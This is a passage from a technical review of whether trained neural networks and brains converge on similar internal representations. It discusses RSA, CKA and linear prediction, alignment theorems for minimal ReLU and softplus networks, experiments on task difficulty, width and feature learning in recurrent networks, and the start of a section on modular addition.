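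This only partly supports the linear theory. Duplicating every unit doubles every inner product, which changes the scale of the geometry but not its shape, yet duplication still made the networks less robust. Some of the lost robustness must therefore come from the code's greater size or redundancy rather than from a change in its shape.

### What this means for RSA and linear prediction

Braun and colleagues tested the usual comparison methods by moving networks randomly through a set of solutions that all performed the task perfectly and comparing the networks' hidden layers along the way. Some pairs of networks computed the same function and others did not.

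Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave correlations that fluctuated unpredictably when either representation was task-agnostic, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores were constant when both representations were task-specific, but a minimum representation norm network and a minimum weight norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function. A low RSA score is therefore weak evidence that two systems do different things, unless there is reason to think the same constraints determined both representations.

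Linear prediction was slightly better on average when the functions matched, but the type of solution mattered much more. Task-agnostic representations predicted others well, even across different functions, while task-specific ones predicted task-agnostic ones poorly. The reason is that task-agnostic representations also carry information irrelevant to the task, so they span more dimensions. The test probably contributed to the size of this effect, because it used only four training examples, few enough for a four-dimensional representation to fit any responses. Still, the asymmetry suggests that a large network may predict a brain area well simply because it contains more information than the area does.

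The same freedom may explain representational drift, the gradual change in neural responses observed in several species while behaviour stays stable. In the simulations, a linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed as the hidden representation drifted, although the network's output never changed. A fixed decoder can fail even if the drift only rotates the representation.

### Why trained networks may still align

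Braun and colleagues still expect many trained systems to have similar representations, because task-specific representations are better at tolerating noise in a system's connections. Brains may benefit from this tolerance because synapses fluctuate. In artificial networks, weight decay and the built-in biases of gradient descent may also favor task-specific representations. But Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of the learning process rather than a general principle, and say that no one should assume without justification that systems with matching functions have matching representations.

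Whether training has such a bias depends on the method. *From Plato to Aristotle* analysed linear networks trained with gradient flow to reconstruct their input. Gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, never changes the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. In the example above, this matrix is zero for the original network but not for the one altered by Q, so training that starts with weights close to zero cannot end at the altered network. Training that starts from larger random weights also keeps the matrix's initial value, regardless of how much data is used.

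The experiments supported this. With ordinary gradient descent in small steps, none of the 48 pairs of networks tested at each sample size met the preset standard of agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. None of 500 pairs in the limit of infinite data met it either. With weight decay or small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more data alone makes representations converge.

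Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, reached a different conclusion about weight decay, which they found leaves networks unaligned when they receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs. They too note that almost all of the best solutions in deep linear networks are unaligned. But stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps based on small batches of examples, behaves approximately as if it penalised large gradients. They proved that the solutions that minimise this penalty have the same representation in every layer, up to rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth and their inputs are transformed differently, provided that their remaining errors are independent of the input. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports the same contrast between weight decay and stochastic gradient descent, with experiments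 on linear and nonlinear networks.

The two results on weight decay are compatible because minimum weight norm solutions depend on the inputs as well as the task. Weight decay can align two networks that receive the same inputs, but not necessarily two that receive different inputs, such as signals from an eye and a camera. For minimum representation norm solutions, an invertible transformation of the inputs leaves the similarity matrix of their representations unchanged. Robustness to parameter noise is therefore a better candidate explanation than small weights for the match between brains and machines, at least in linear networks.

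In nonlinear networks, researchers have found unusual solutions by searching for them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks on standard neuroscience-style tasks and penalized activity that could be linearly predicted from the activity of earlier networks. The new networks solved the tasks with different geometry and dynamics, which ordinary training had not produced.

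*From Plato to Aristotle* also compared a small linear layer near the output of image classifiers across separate training runs. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on both distances and nearest neighbours. Without weight decay, the imbalance between weight matrices made distances differ more between runs, as the theory predicts. All 96 pairs still agreed on nearest neighbours, which the researchers had not expected.

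## Theorems that make minimal networks align

In a linear network, later weights can undo any invertible change to the hidden layer, so the task alone barely constrains that layer's geometry. Most networks, however, apply a nonlinear function to each unit's activity before passing it on, and later weights can then undo far fewer changes. Yamins and Nayebi used this fact to turn the contravariance principle into theorems. They proved that, under certain conditions, two networks that match up to a linear map must also match unit by unit.

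Part of their aim was to explain why single units match at all. A linear map can relate two populations even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other. Yet networks trained only to label photographs correctly develop early filters that respond to stripes of a particular orientation and width, as many neurons in V1 do. Yamins and Nayebi also cite Khosla and colleagues (2024), who found that individual units, filters or voxels (the small volumes that a brain scanner measures) can respond more alike in brains and networks than a linear match requires. Directions in activity space that coincide with single units and match across systems are called *privileged axes*. RSA and linear CKA cannot detect them, because rotating the activity space changes neither measure.

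### Weak and strong alignment

In the theorems, a layer's weighted sums are z = Wh + b, where h is the previous layer's output, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. The nonlinear function is either a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or a softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of a ReLU. The theorems compare z before the nonlinear function is applied.

Networks A and B are *weakly aligned* at a layer if

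z_B = T z_A + a

for every input, where the matrix T and the vector a are fixed and T never sends two different points to the same place. A map of this form is called affine. Weak alignment is what linear prediction tests for, except that here the prediction has to be perfect.

The networks are *strongly aligned* at a layer if each unit of A matches its own coordinate of B, up to a constant factor. The factor can be any nonzero number for ReLU units but must be 1 for softplus units.

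Weak alignment at one layer does not imply strong alignment. For example, two layers that differ by a 45-degree rotation are weakly aligned, but no unit in one matches a unit in the other. The first theorem is about networks that are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, one before a nonlinearity and one after it.

### Why a kink forces units to match

Suppose network A has two ReLU units whose values before the nonlinearity are x and y. The inputs cover every combination of x and y between −1 and 1. Network B has the same values rotated by 45 degrees, so its units receive (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. The two networks are weakly aligned at this layer.

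When y is held at 0.5 and x increases from −1 to 1, A's first unit outputs zero until x reaches 0 and then rises, while its second unit stays constant. If A's next layer uses the first unit, the values in that layer change slope only at x = 0. B's first unit switches on at x = −0.5 and its second switches off at x = 0.5, so the values in B's next layer can change slope only at those two points.

No affine map can turn one network's next layer into the other's. An affine map can rescale and combine slopes, but it cannot move a kink to a different input, and it cannot remove a kink because T maps different points to different points. So if A and B were also weakly aligned at the next layer, the rotation would have been impossible.

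The general proof follows the same reasoning. Each ReLU unit that matters creates a kink along the boundary where its value is zero. B must have a kink along the same boundary, so one of B's units must be zero there too. Two affine functions that are zero on the same boundary are multiples of each other, so the two units are partners.

A softplus unit has a smooth bump of curvature instead of a kink. Yamins and Nayebi matched the bumps in the two networks one at a time, starting with the sharpest, and reached the same conclusion.

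### Counting the units that a task needs

The argument applies only to units whose nonlinearity makes a difference, which Yamins and Nayebi call *used axes*. A ReLU unit is used if some inputs in the task make it positive and others make it negative, and if the next layer gives it nonzero weight. A unit that is always negative contributes nothing, and one that is always positive just passes on a weighted sum, which the next layer could compute without a nonlinearity.

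They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by its *used-axis budget*, m. This is the smallest number of used axes in that layer with which a network of the given overall design can perform the task to a stated standard. Since every network that meets the standard has at least m used axes, and the theorem matches all of them,

share of aligned axes ≥ m/d,

where d is the width of the layer in network A.

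If m = 80 and d = 100, at least 80% of A's units have partners in B. If d = 400, the guaranteed minimum falls to 20%, because it still covers only 80 units and the task does not require the other 320. Those units may still align, since the theorem matches every unit the network uses, but the network may not use them.

The informal principle could rank two tasks only if every solution to one also solved the other. For such a pair, this definition gives the harder task a budget at least as large as the easier task's, as it should. It also lets us rank unrelated tasks, although the order could differ from layer to layer.

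Nobody yet knows m for a realistic task. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks. They point out that m should be compared with the width of a layer, not the much larger number of weights. They also note that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that these models use their extra capacity. But m is a minimum over every network that could do the task, including ones that training would never find. So trained networks might use most of their units even if m is small, and the bound would then guarantee little.

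Real networks are also never perfectly aligned. For approximate alignment, Yamins and Nayebi count a unit as matched if the match reaches a chosen quality θ between 0 and 1, and they subtract an error term from m/d. The term grows with the square of the prediction errors at the two layers. For example, if the errors are large enough to allow 10 mismatched units, the guarantee for m = 80 and d = 100 falls from 80% to 70%. The term also depends on a constant that they prove is positive but do not calculate, so nobody can yet say how small the errors have to be.

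### Zippering

The first theorem assumes that networks are already weakly aligned at successive layers. A second set of theorems concerns why they might be. These theorems are named after a pattern that Thobani and colleagues found in image-recognition networks trained from different random seeds, where a graph of similarity through the layers looks like the teeth of a zip. Before each nonlinearity, a linear map could predict one network's units from another's quite well. After the nonlinearity, the match was much poorer, especially in the intermediate layers, but the next layer's weights improved it again.

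Thobani and colleagues used this pattern to improve predictions between networks. Their "Zippering Transform" inverts the softplus function, applies a linear map and then applies softplus again. For real neurons, whose activation function is unknown, they approximate both the function and its inverse.

Yamins and Nayebi proved that alignment can spread backwards from the last layer compared. Suppose networks A and B are weakly aligned at that layer. Each network's values there are a weighted sum of the outputs of the units one layer earlier, so the two networks give two ways of writing the same function as a sum of nonlinear terms. If each term can be identified from the sum, the terms must correspond one to one, and the earlier layers are strongly aligned. Strong alignment implies weak alignment, so the same argument applies one layer further back.

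In a related theorem, the networks can differ in depth, and the partners of one layer's units can be spread over several neighbouring layers of the deeper network.

The saw-tooth pattern only partly supports the theorem. In the ideal case, B's units are A's units reordered and rescaled by positive factors. Their outputs after the nonlinearity would then match as well as their inputs do, and there would be no teeth. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the teeth to activity that is specific to each seed and irrelevant to the task, which the next layer's weights filter out. If they are right, networks trained on a hard task still have a good deal of activity that the task did not determine.

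### What minimality rules out

The backward argument requires each layer to be *minimal*, which means that every unit has an effect on the layer's output that no other unit could have produced. For a ReLU unit, part of the kink where its input crosses zero must belong to that unit alone. This rules out duplicate units. It also rules out pairs of units with opposite inputs, because their kinks can cancel, as in ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. For softplus units, Yamins and Nayebi extend the network to complex inputs, where log(1 + eᵗ) has singular points. Following the output once around such a point changes it by 2πi times the unit's outgoing weights, which gives each unit a signature.

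Minimality is not a very demanding requirement, because researchers can delete or merge unused and duplicate units and apply the theorem to the rest. But minimality is not quite sufficient. Suppose one ReLU unit receives x and another receives x − ReLU(−x − 1). When x is at least −1, both receive x. When x is below −1, they receive different values (−2 and −3 at x = −2), but both values are negative, so both units output zero. The units therefore always have the same output, even though they don't always receive the same value. Because of cases like this, a single kink cannot identify a ReLU unit in a deep network, and the theorem requires that several kinks in different regions of the input all match the unit to the same partner. Yamins and Nayebi call this condition "clobberingly strong" and suspect that there is a better way to handle the ReLU case.

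A stranger exception exists for softplus. Write σ for the softplus function and let κ = σ(η) for some number η. Then, for every t,

σ(η − σ(t)) + σ(η − σ(κ − t)) = κ.

One network can therefore compute the first term, while another computes the second and subtracts it from κ. Their outputs are always equal, but their hidden units differ. ChatGPT-5.5-Pro, which also suggested key steps in the zippering proofs, took several hours to find this example. Yamins and Nayebi use it to construct a pair of networks with 15 parameters each. The family of exceptions has only 12 free parameters, because one weight must be exactly −1 and two others must be exactly 0. Almost any small change to these three weights breaks the exception.

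Yamins and Nayebi proved that such exceptions have measure zero, provided the theorem's conditions hold for at least one network in each relevant family. Weights chosen at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of producing an exception, just as a randomly chosen real number has zero probability of being exactly −1.

### How errors grow through the layers

The last layers of two trained networks never agree exactly. For ReLU networks, the approximate version of the zippering theorem is

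share of aligned axes ≥ 1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d),

where e is the mismatch at the last layer and θ is again the required quality of a match. L is the product of one factor for each layer that the argument passes through, and each factor limits how much the error can grow in that step.

Suppose d = 100, θ = 0.9, e = 0.01 and every layer's factor is 2. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has calculated the factors for a real network.

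| Layers back from the last | Guaranteed share of aligned units |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.96% |
| 3 | 99.4% |
| 5 | 89.8% |
| 6 | 59.0% |
| 7 | none |

The theorem's guarantee stays strong for several layers and then abruptly disappears. The networks could still be aligned seven layers back, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

This makes the exceptions important even though they have measure zero. The factors become very large when different changes to a layer's weights have almost the same effect on its output, as happens near some of the exceptional cases. Training could therefore make the bound useless by ending up near one of these cases, even if it never landed exactly on one, and the networks near an exception do not have measure zero.

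### An earlier theorem about agents

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reached a more general but weaker conclusion. For agents that predict the results of their actions, it measures performance by regret, the shortfall from the best possible result. Agents with low average regret over a structured family of tasks must have the internal structure that those tasks test for. If two agents are also minimal and their regret on the same tasks approaches zero, there is a reversible map between their internal states.

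A reversible map between two agents' representations shows that both agents keep the same distinctions, but it need not preserve distances. Representations that are close together in one agent can be far apart in the other, so the agents' similarity matrices could differ greatly. The later theorems apply only to certain kinds of network, but they limit the map to reordering and rescaling units.

### Where to look in a transformer

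Transformers carry information from block to block in a *residual stream*, a vector to which each block adds its results. Each block has an attention branch and an MLP branch. In the attention branch, several heads move information between positions in the input, such as words or image patches. The MLP branch is a small ordinary network applied at each position.

| Part of the transformer | What the theorems match |
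| --- | --- |
| Hidden units of the MLP branch | Single units |
| Attention branch | Whole heads, by where they attend and what they output |
| Residual stream | The stream as a whole, up to an affine map |

Single coordinates inside an attention head cannot match in general. A head compares positions using the product of two matrices, so any change to one matrix that the other reverses does not affect the head's behaviour. Similarly, in an idealised transformer, we could mix all the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, without changing the output.

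This may explain a negative result that Yamins and Nayebi discuss. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) found that vision transformers matched well under linear maps and rotations but showed little sign of matching unit by unit. The tests used the residual stream, where the theory predicts no unit-level match. Researchers could test the theory fairly directly by comparing the hidden units of the MLP branch, where it does predict one. The proofs cover MLP branches with ReLU or softplus units, but many transformers use GELU instead. Yamins and Nayebi expect similar results for GELU but have not proved the zippering theorem for it.

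### Why RSA and CKA can still disagree

Even perfect strong alignment does not guarantee a high score on RSA or CKA, because the theorems ensure that the kinds of unit match, but not the number of copies of each. In the earlier example of a cat, a dog and a car, multiplying the response of system A's second unit by ten lowered RSA by rank to 0.50 and linear CKA to 0.62. Replacing that unit with 100 identical copies has the same effect on the geometry, because squared distances add up over units. Linear prediction is still perfect, because regression can divide one weight among all the copies.

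Building on work by Theiss and colleagues (2026), Yamins and Nayebi split a similarity matrix into a core that comes from the units the computation needs and a remainder that comes from redundant ones. They showed that, with rare exceptions, the function a layer computes determines the core, apart from the weight given to each unit. The remainder can outweigh the core in a raw comparison, so they also describe ways to remove the effects of redundancy before comparing two systems.

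Uneven sampling of neurons can have the same effect as duplication, since an electrode array may record many cells of one type and few of another. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that either duplication or uneven sampling could explain the results of Soni and colleagues (2024), who scored many models against brain data using three measures. The models' scores correlated at 0.73 between linear prediction and RSA, 0.67 between linear prediction and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA.

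They conclude that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot". That seems premature while the corrections have not been tested on real recordings. Their theory also implies that, among networks that perform well, linear prediction should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite, though Yamins and Nayebi note that many of the networks they compared had random filters and performed poorly.

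### Is convergence "probably inevitable"?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is "probably inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard tasks. The proofs make this plausible for two networks that compute the same function, but networks can share a task without doing so. For example, two image classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree about many pictures. Nielsen and colleagues showed that even classifiers that give nearly the same probabilities can have considerably different representations.

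The zippering bound does not contain the budget m, so it applies to minimal networks that compute the same function whether that function is easy or hard. Difficulty could still matter indirectly if fewer functions can solve hard tasks or if hard tasks make networks use more of their units, but the theorems do not establish that hard tasks lead networks to agree at the last layer.

It is also uncertain whether real systems are close enough to minimal. When a penalty reorganised the units in Bertram and colleagues' digit networks, the networks kept the same accuracy and almost the same RSA scores, as one would expect if they had far more units than the task needed. Yamins and Nayebi propose estimating m by narrowing layers, removing units or retraining networks at smaller widths.

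They speculate that evolution favours minimality in brains because it saves energy. This is reasonable, but neurons are noisy, and several cells with similar tuning give a more reliable signal than one. A brain might therefore keep redundant neurons despite the energy they use, and this redundancy would have to be removed before the theorems apply. Exact copies would be a minor problem because they can be merged, but neurons with slightly different tuning cannot, so each would need its own match in the artificial network.

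Yamins and Nayebi have not proved that training avoids the exceptional cases, though they see no immediate reason why it would favour them. Gradient descent is much more likely to reach some solutions than others, so a result about randomly drawn weights may not hold for trained networks. Sparse wiring could also matter. The softplus exception requires certain weights to be exactly zero, which is rare in a densely connected network but normal in a brain, where most pairs of neurons have no direct connection. It also requires a weight of exactly −1, which would still be unusual. A fair comparison would use networks that share the brain's sparse wiring.

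## Experiments that vary task difficulty, network size and training

The theorems on minimal networks do not establish that training on a harder task makes networks more alike. Researchers can test this by training many networks on easier and harder versions of a task and measuring how much they differ. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,400 networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, and also varied the networks' width and how they learned.

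Their networks were recurrent, which means that the hidden units feed back into themselves at every time step. If xₜ is the input at time *t*, the hidden activity is

hₜ = tanh(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b),

where tanh squashes each unit's value to between −1 and 1, and a weighted sum of hₜ gives the output. The feedback lets the network hold a memory. It also means that a solution is a path through activity space, so two networks can differ in how they move as well as in where they are.

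### Four tasks and three kinds of difference

| Task | What the network has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Flip-flop | Remember the last pulse, +1 or −1, on each of several channels |
| Delayed discrimination | Compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay |
| Sine wave generation | Produce a wave at the frequency that a constant input specifies |
| Path integration | Keep track of position from speed and direction |

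Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting weights in each of 68 conditions. They stopped training soon after the error fell below a threshold set for the task, so the networks performed about equally well. They measured solution degeneracy, the variation among those networks, at three levels.

To compare dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from its recent ones. They then measured the distance between two networks' rules after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible, and averaged this distance over all 1,225 pairs. As a check, they also compared two halves of a single network's activity, and the distances were about ten times smaller.

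For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after reordering the units of one to match the other as closely as possible. For behaviour, they tested the networks on trials twice as long as those in training (or, for delayed discrimination, with twice the delay) and took the standard deviation of the errors.

### What each factor did

Three changes made the tasks harder. The first, adding channels, multiplies what the network has to keep track of. A flip-flop with three channels has 8 states to remember, and one with four has 16. The other two applied only to delayed discrimination. One lengthened the delay, and the other required the network to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. Adding this objective makes the task harder in Cao and Yamins's strict sense, since any network that reports both has also solved the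 original task.

| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour on longer trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder task | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stronger feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Wider network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Low-rank or sparse regularization | Lower | Lower | Lower |

All three kinds of difficulty had the same effects. More channels also made dynamics more alike and weights less alike in gated recurrent networks (GRUs), which learn to control what they keep in memory, but Huang and colleagues tested GRUs on only one task. In another set of networks that predicted a chaotic system, all four factors had the effects on dynamics and weights listed in the table.

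The result for dynamics is good evidence for the contravariance principle, but the result for weights shows that having fewer solutions does not bring them closer together on every measure. Huang and colleagues suggest that solutions to harder tasks lie further apart in weight space, and that networks have to move further from their random starting points to reach them. They confirmed that weights changed more during training on harder tasks.

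The weight measure has a problem, however, because it depends on the overall size of the weights. Doubling every weight in both networks doubles the distance between them, so some of the increase on harder tasks could come from larger weights. Similarly, regularization may lower the distance partly by shrinking weights. The comparison across widths is even more doubtful, because Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of weights. If matched weights typically differ by 0.1, the distance is 6.4 between two 64-unit networks and 25.6 between two 256-unit networks. Dividing these distances by 4,096 and 65,536 weights makes the wider networks appear four times more alike. The measures of dynamics and behaviour do not have this problem.

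One regularization penalty favours low-rank weight matrices, which confine the recurrent input to a few directions, and the other pushes individual weights to zero. Both reduced variation on all four tasks. Huang and colleagues think the penalties remove features unnecessary for the task. This agrees with Braun and colleagues' finding in linear networks that pressures beyond the task can determine the representation.

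### When only the representations are compared

When Huang and colleagues compared static representations, however, the four factors had no uniform effect on similarity. The comparison used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which reduces each network's activity to its main directions and then finds the combinations of those directions that correlate best across the two networks.

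Their explanation is that recurrent networks compute by moving from state to state, while SVCCA treats each moment as a separate sample and would give the same score if the moments were shuffled. Two networks could follow similar rules for moving between states and still have different geometry. This is plausible, but it means the study supports contravariance only for dynamics and does not show that harder tasks make representational geometry more alike. SVCCA is also a poor test of geometric similarity because, like linear prediction, it ignores how far the activity is stretched along the directions it keeps.

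### Feature learning

A network can learn a task in two ways. In *lazy* learning, its hidden activity stays close to what the random starting weights produced, and training mostly finds a good way to read it out. In *rich* learning, also called feature learning, training reshapes the hidden activity.

Huang and colleagues controlled the amount of feature learning with one number, γ. They divided the network's output by γ and raised the learning rate in proportion. A larger γ weakens the output, so the hidden layer has to change more before the network can produce the right answer, which means more feature learning. Networks with a large γ had more similar dynamics, presumably because lazy networks, those with a small γ, keep random features that differ from one starting point to the next. The weights of large-γ networks were less alike because they had moved further from their starting values.

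But behaviour on longer trials became more variable. In three of the tasks the average error on those trials also rose, which suggests that the networks had overfitted to the training conditions. Networks that look alike on a familiar task may therefore respond differently to an unfamiliar one, and a neuroscientist who compares a model with an animal only on the trained task could miss the difference.

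Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, analysed how much networks differ because of their random starting weights. Feature learning can reduce the final differences in two-layer networks, but in deeper networks with strong feature learning, differences in the similarity matrices can build up considerably from layer to layer.

### Why wider networks can be more alike

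Huang and colleagues found that wider recurrent networks vary less from one another, as the capacity hypothesis would predict. Doubling the width of a recurrent layer from 128 to 256 units raises the number of recurrent weights from 16,384 to 65,536. The larger network has at least as many solutions, since it can leave its extra units silent. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that the number of solutions determines how much networks vary.

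Widening a network in the usual way tends to make its learning lazier, so the experiments had to separate the effect of width from that of feature learning. They used maximal update parameterization (μP), which scales the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning about equally strong at every width. With the usual scaling, wider networks were still more alike on most tasks. The exception was the three-channel flip-flop, where the widest networks learned lazily and their dynamics became more varied.

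Averaging partly explains the effect of width. Each entry of a similarity matrix can be written as an average, over all units, of the product of a unit's responses to two inputs. If the units behave like independent draws from the same distribution, the random part of this average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Quadrupling the width then halves the typical difference between two networks' similarity matrices, even if no unit in one network has a counterpart in the other.

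Even untrained networks become more similar to each other as they get wider. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* attributes the similarity of networks with random features to the law of large numbers, an averaging effect. Greater similarity between wide networks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the task has constrained them.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested the effect of averaging over more neurons in trained image classifiers and transformers, also using μP. As width increased, the similarity matrices and the transformers' attention patterns approached those of the widest network. The variance in outputs across networks with different starting points was roughly inversely proportional to width.

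On harder tasks, networks had to be wider before they trained almost exactly like even wider ones. The width needed was about 128 on a large set of small images, about 512 on ImageNet and about 4,000 on Wikipedia text. A harder task can therefore leave a network of fixed width further from its wide limit, which complicates any simple link between difficulty and convergence. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not reproduce those of a wide one, so narrow networks differ from wide ones systematically as well as randomly.

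Averaging within the layer being compared cannot explain every effect of width. Nielsen and colleagues varied the hidden layers of classifiers from 16 to 256 units and found that wider classifiers had more similar representations, even though the final representation they compared always had two units.

### How training chooses among extra solutions

The bias of training is the other main reason. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) worked out this bias exactly for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units that learns a linear function of its inputs.

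Suppose the target is simply the first of two inputs, *u*. Two hidden units are enough, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, and with only two units there is no other way to do it, apart from rescaling or reordering them. With four units, the network can also use the fact that

u = ½(u + v) + ½(u − v),

where *v* is the second input. One pair of units computes u + v and the other computes u − v. All four respond to *v*, which is irrelevant to the task, but its effects cancel in the output. Other angles work as well, so at a width of four or more there are infinitely many such solutions.

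Stochastic gradient descent could stay at any of these solutions if it started there, since the error is already zero. But Tsikouras and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent brings every unit close to the direction of *u* or its opposite when the initial weights are small enough and the inputs are Gaussian. At first the network's output is almost zero, so the error is almost equal to the target. This error pulls every unit along the target direction with a strength that does not depend on where the unit points. The part of each unit's weights along *u* grows exponentially while the rest stays about the same size, so the units line up before the network has learned to fit the target.

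The starting weights still determine how much each unit contributes. In experiments with 4, 16 and 64 units, the contributions predicted from the starting weights correlated with the final ones at 0.948 or more on a logarithmic scale. How the contributions are divided hardly affects the geometry. Units that point the same way have identical responses apart from scale, and their total strength is fixed, so networks with different divisions have nearly the same similarity matrix. The extra parameters make many geometries possible, but training ends near one of them.

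The proof covers only linear targets, but it shows why the number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how much trained networks will differ from one another.

### Data and training time

The amount of data matters too, and more of it does not always help. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples from the same source. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, and under some simplifying assumptions, the correlation between the directions that the two hidden layers represent is

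ρ = S / (S + 1/(r − 1)) if r > 1, and ρ = rS / (S + 1/(1 − r)) if r < 1,

where S is the ratio of signal to noise and *r* is the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs. If signal and noise are equally strong, the formula gives the following values.

| Examples per input, *r* | Correlation, ρ |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 |

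Agreement is worst near r = 1, where the network can only just fit every example, including the noise. The simulated network had 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, giving it 20,100 weights, but it reached this point at 200 examples because it could only compute a linear function with 200 coefficients. Nonlinear networks also agreed least near the point where they could only just fit the data. Better performance on new examples did not always go with better agreement.

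Language models can also improve during training while agreeing less with each other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of transformers with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five random seeds for each size. Their predictions quickly became more alike until about step 256, as the models learned how common each word is. The predictions then became less alike until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, although the models kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The study compared outputs, so the hidden representations may have behaved differently.

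### Tasks with several kinds of solution

Networks can fall into distinct types that an average distance may not reveal. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 recurrent networks on each of three tasks and sorted them by the structure of their dynamics. In one task, the network receives two pulses, "ready" and "set", and must respond after "set" with a delay equal to the gap between the pulses. Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the networks.

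Some networks timed the two intervals along separate paths. Others used one path for both, in effect counting down from the longest interval they had been trained on and jumping back to an earlier point when "set" arrived. The two types behaved differently outside the training range, where the second type could respond before "set" had arrived.

Delayed discrimination, which Huang and colleagues also used, had several types of solution too. Some networks stored the size of the first pulse in a nearly steady state and others in an oscillation. The networks' small size may account for some of the variety, since they had only 20 to 50 units, compared with 128 in most of Huang and colleagues' experiments. Even networks with two units and four weights can have different solutions. Turner and colleagues also trained 10,000 of these to be in a particular state at a particular time. Some settled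 near the target, some cycled past it and others passed through it once and decayed.

The architecture changed the mix of solutions. The most common type among GRUs on the timing task never appeared among the 400 ordinary networks. The task also mattered. Networks that had to add up one of two input streams, depending on a cue, varied much less. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because that task requires an informative output at every moment, while the others require one only at the end. If so, variation may depend more on how much of a network's activity the task constrains than on how hard the task seems. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) offers a similar explanation for networks that switch between brain-like rhythms. The units for one rhythm stayed largely separate in every run, but the sharing of units among the other three varied.

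### Solutions that ordinary training misses

A task may have other solutions even when networks trained on it always reach the same one. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks on the cued addition task, using four scales of starting weights. All 40 stored the running total as a position along a line of nearly steady states, with one line for each cue. The networks they penalized for resembling an ordinary one stored the total in oscillations instead.

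The researchers had to choose the penalty carefully, because a network could lower its RSA or CKA score almost to zero by keeping the usual solution and adding a large amount of irrelevant activity. They therefore penalized how well the new network's activity predicted the old network's, a measure that adding irrelevant activity cannot reduce.

The penalized networks usually performed somewhat worse than ordinary networks under the training conditions, so strictly speaking they were not equally good solutions. Under heavy noise, however, some of them did better than any ordinary network, including on a task that required remembering an angle for a long time.

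This leaves two possible explanations for Huang and colleagues' main result. Harder tasks may have fewer solutions, or ordinary training may settle more consistently on one of many. Applying the same penalty to progressively harder tasks would help distinguish these explanations, because alternative solutions should become harder to find if harder tasks have fewer of them. Qian and Pehlevan propose experiments of this kind with networks that learn many tasks, but they tested only one task at a time.

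A brain might also favour a solution that training avoids. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studied linear networks that receive a number and have to reproduce it after a delay. Keeping the weights small favours a single pattern of activity that persists through the delay, and gradient descent from small starting weights finds this kind of solution. Keeping activity low favours a long chain, in which a weak signal passes through many patterns and grows just before the network has to reproduce the number.

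With N units and a delay of τ, the total squared activity must be at least τ/N, so larger networks can use longer chains and less activity. When activity must be kept low, the best solution therefore depends on network size. However, the chains are very sensitive to noise inside the network, which limits how far a brain could lengthen them to reduce activity. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, likewise found that internal noise can strongly reduce the number of equally good solutions. In Qian and Pehlevan's models, a compromise between low activity and resistance to noise best reproduced recordings from premotor cortex, where patterns that account for little of the activity strongly affect behaviour.

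## How modular addition produces circles

Modular addition is simple enough that we can work out in advance what a good representation would look like, which nobody could do for most of the tasks in these experiments. It means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Clocks work this way, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. If the fixed number is 97, then 60 + 50 gives 13, the remainder when 110 is divided by 97.

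A network for this task usually has a separate input unit for each number and a separate output for each possible answer. Nothing in the input indicates that 60 is closer to 61 than to 12, so any order among the network's representations must come from learning the answers. These networks often *grok*, meaning they get every training example right long before they can answer pairs they have not seen. By the time they can answer new pairs, they have often arranged the numbers in circles.

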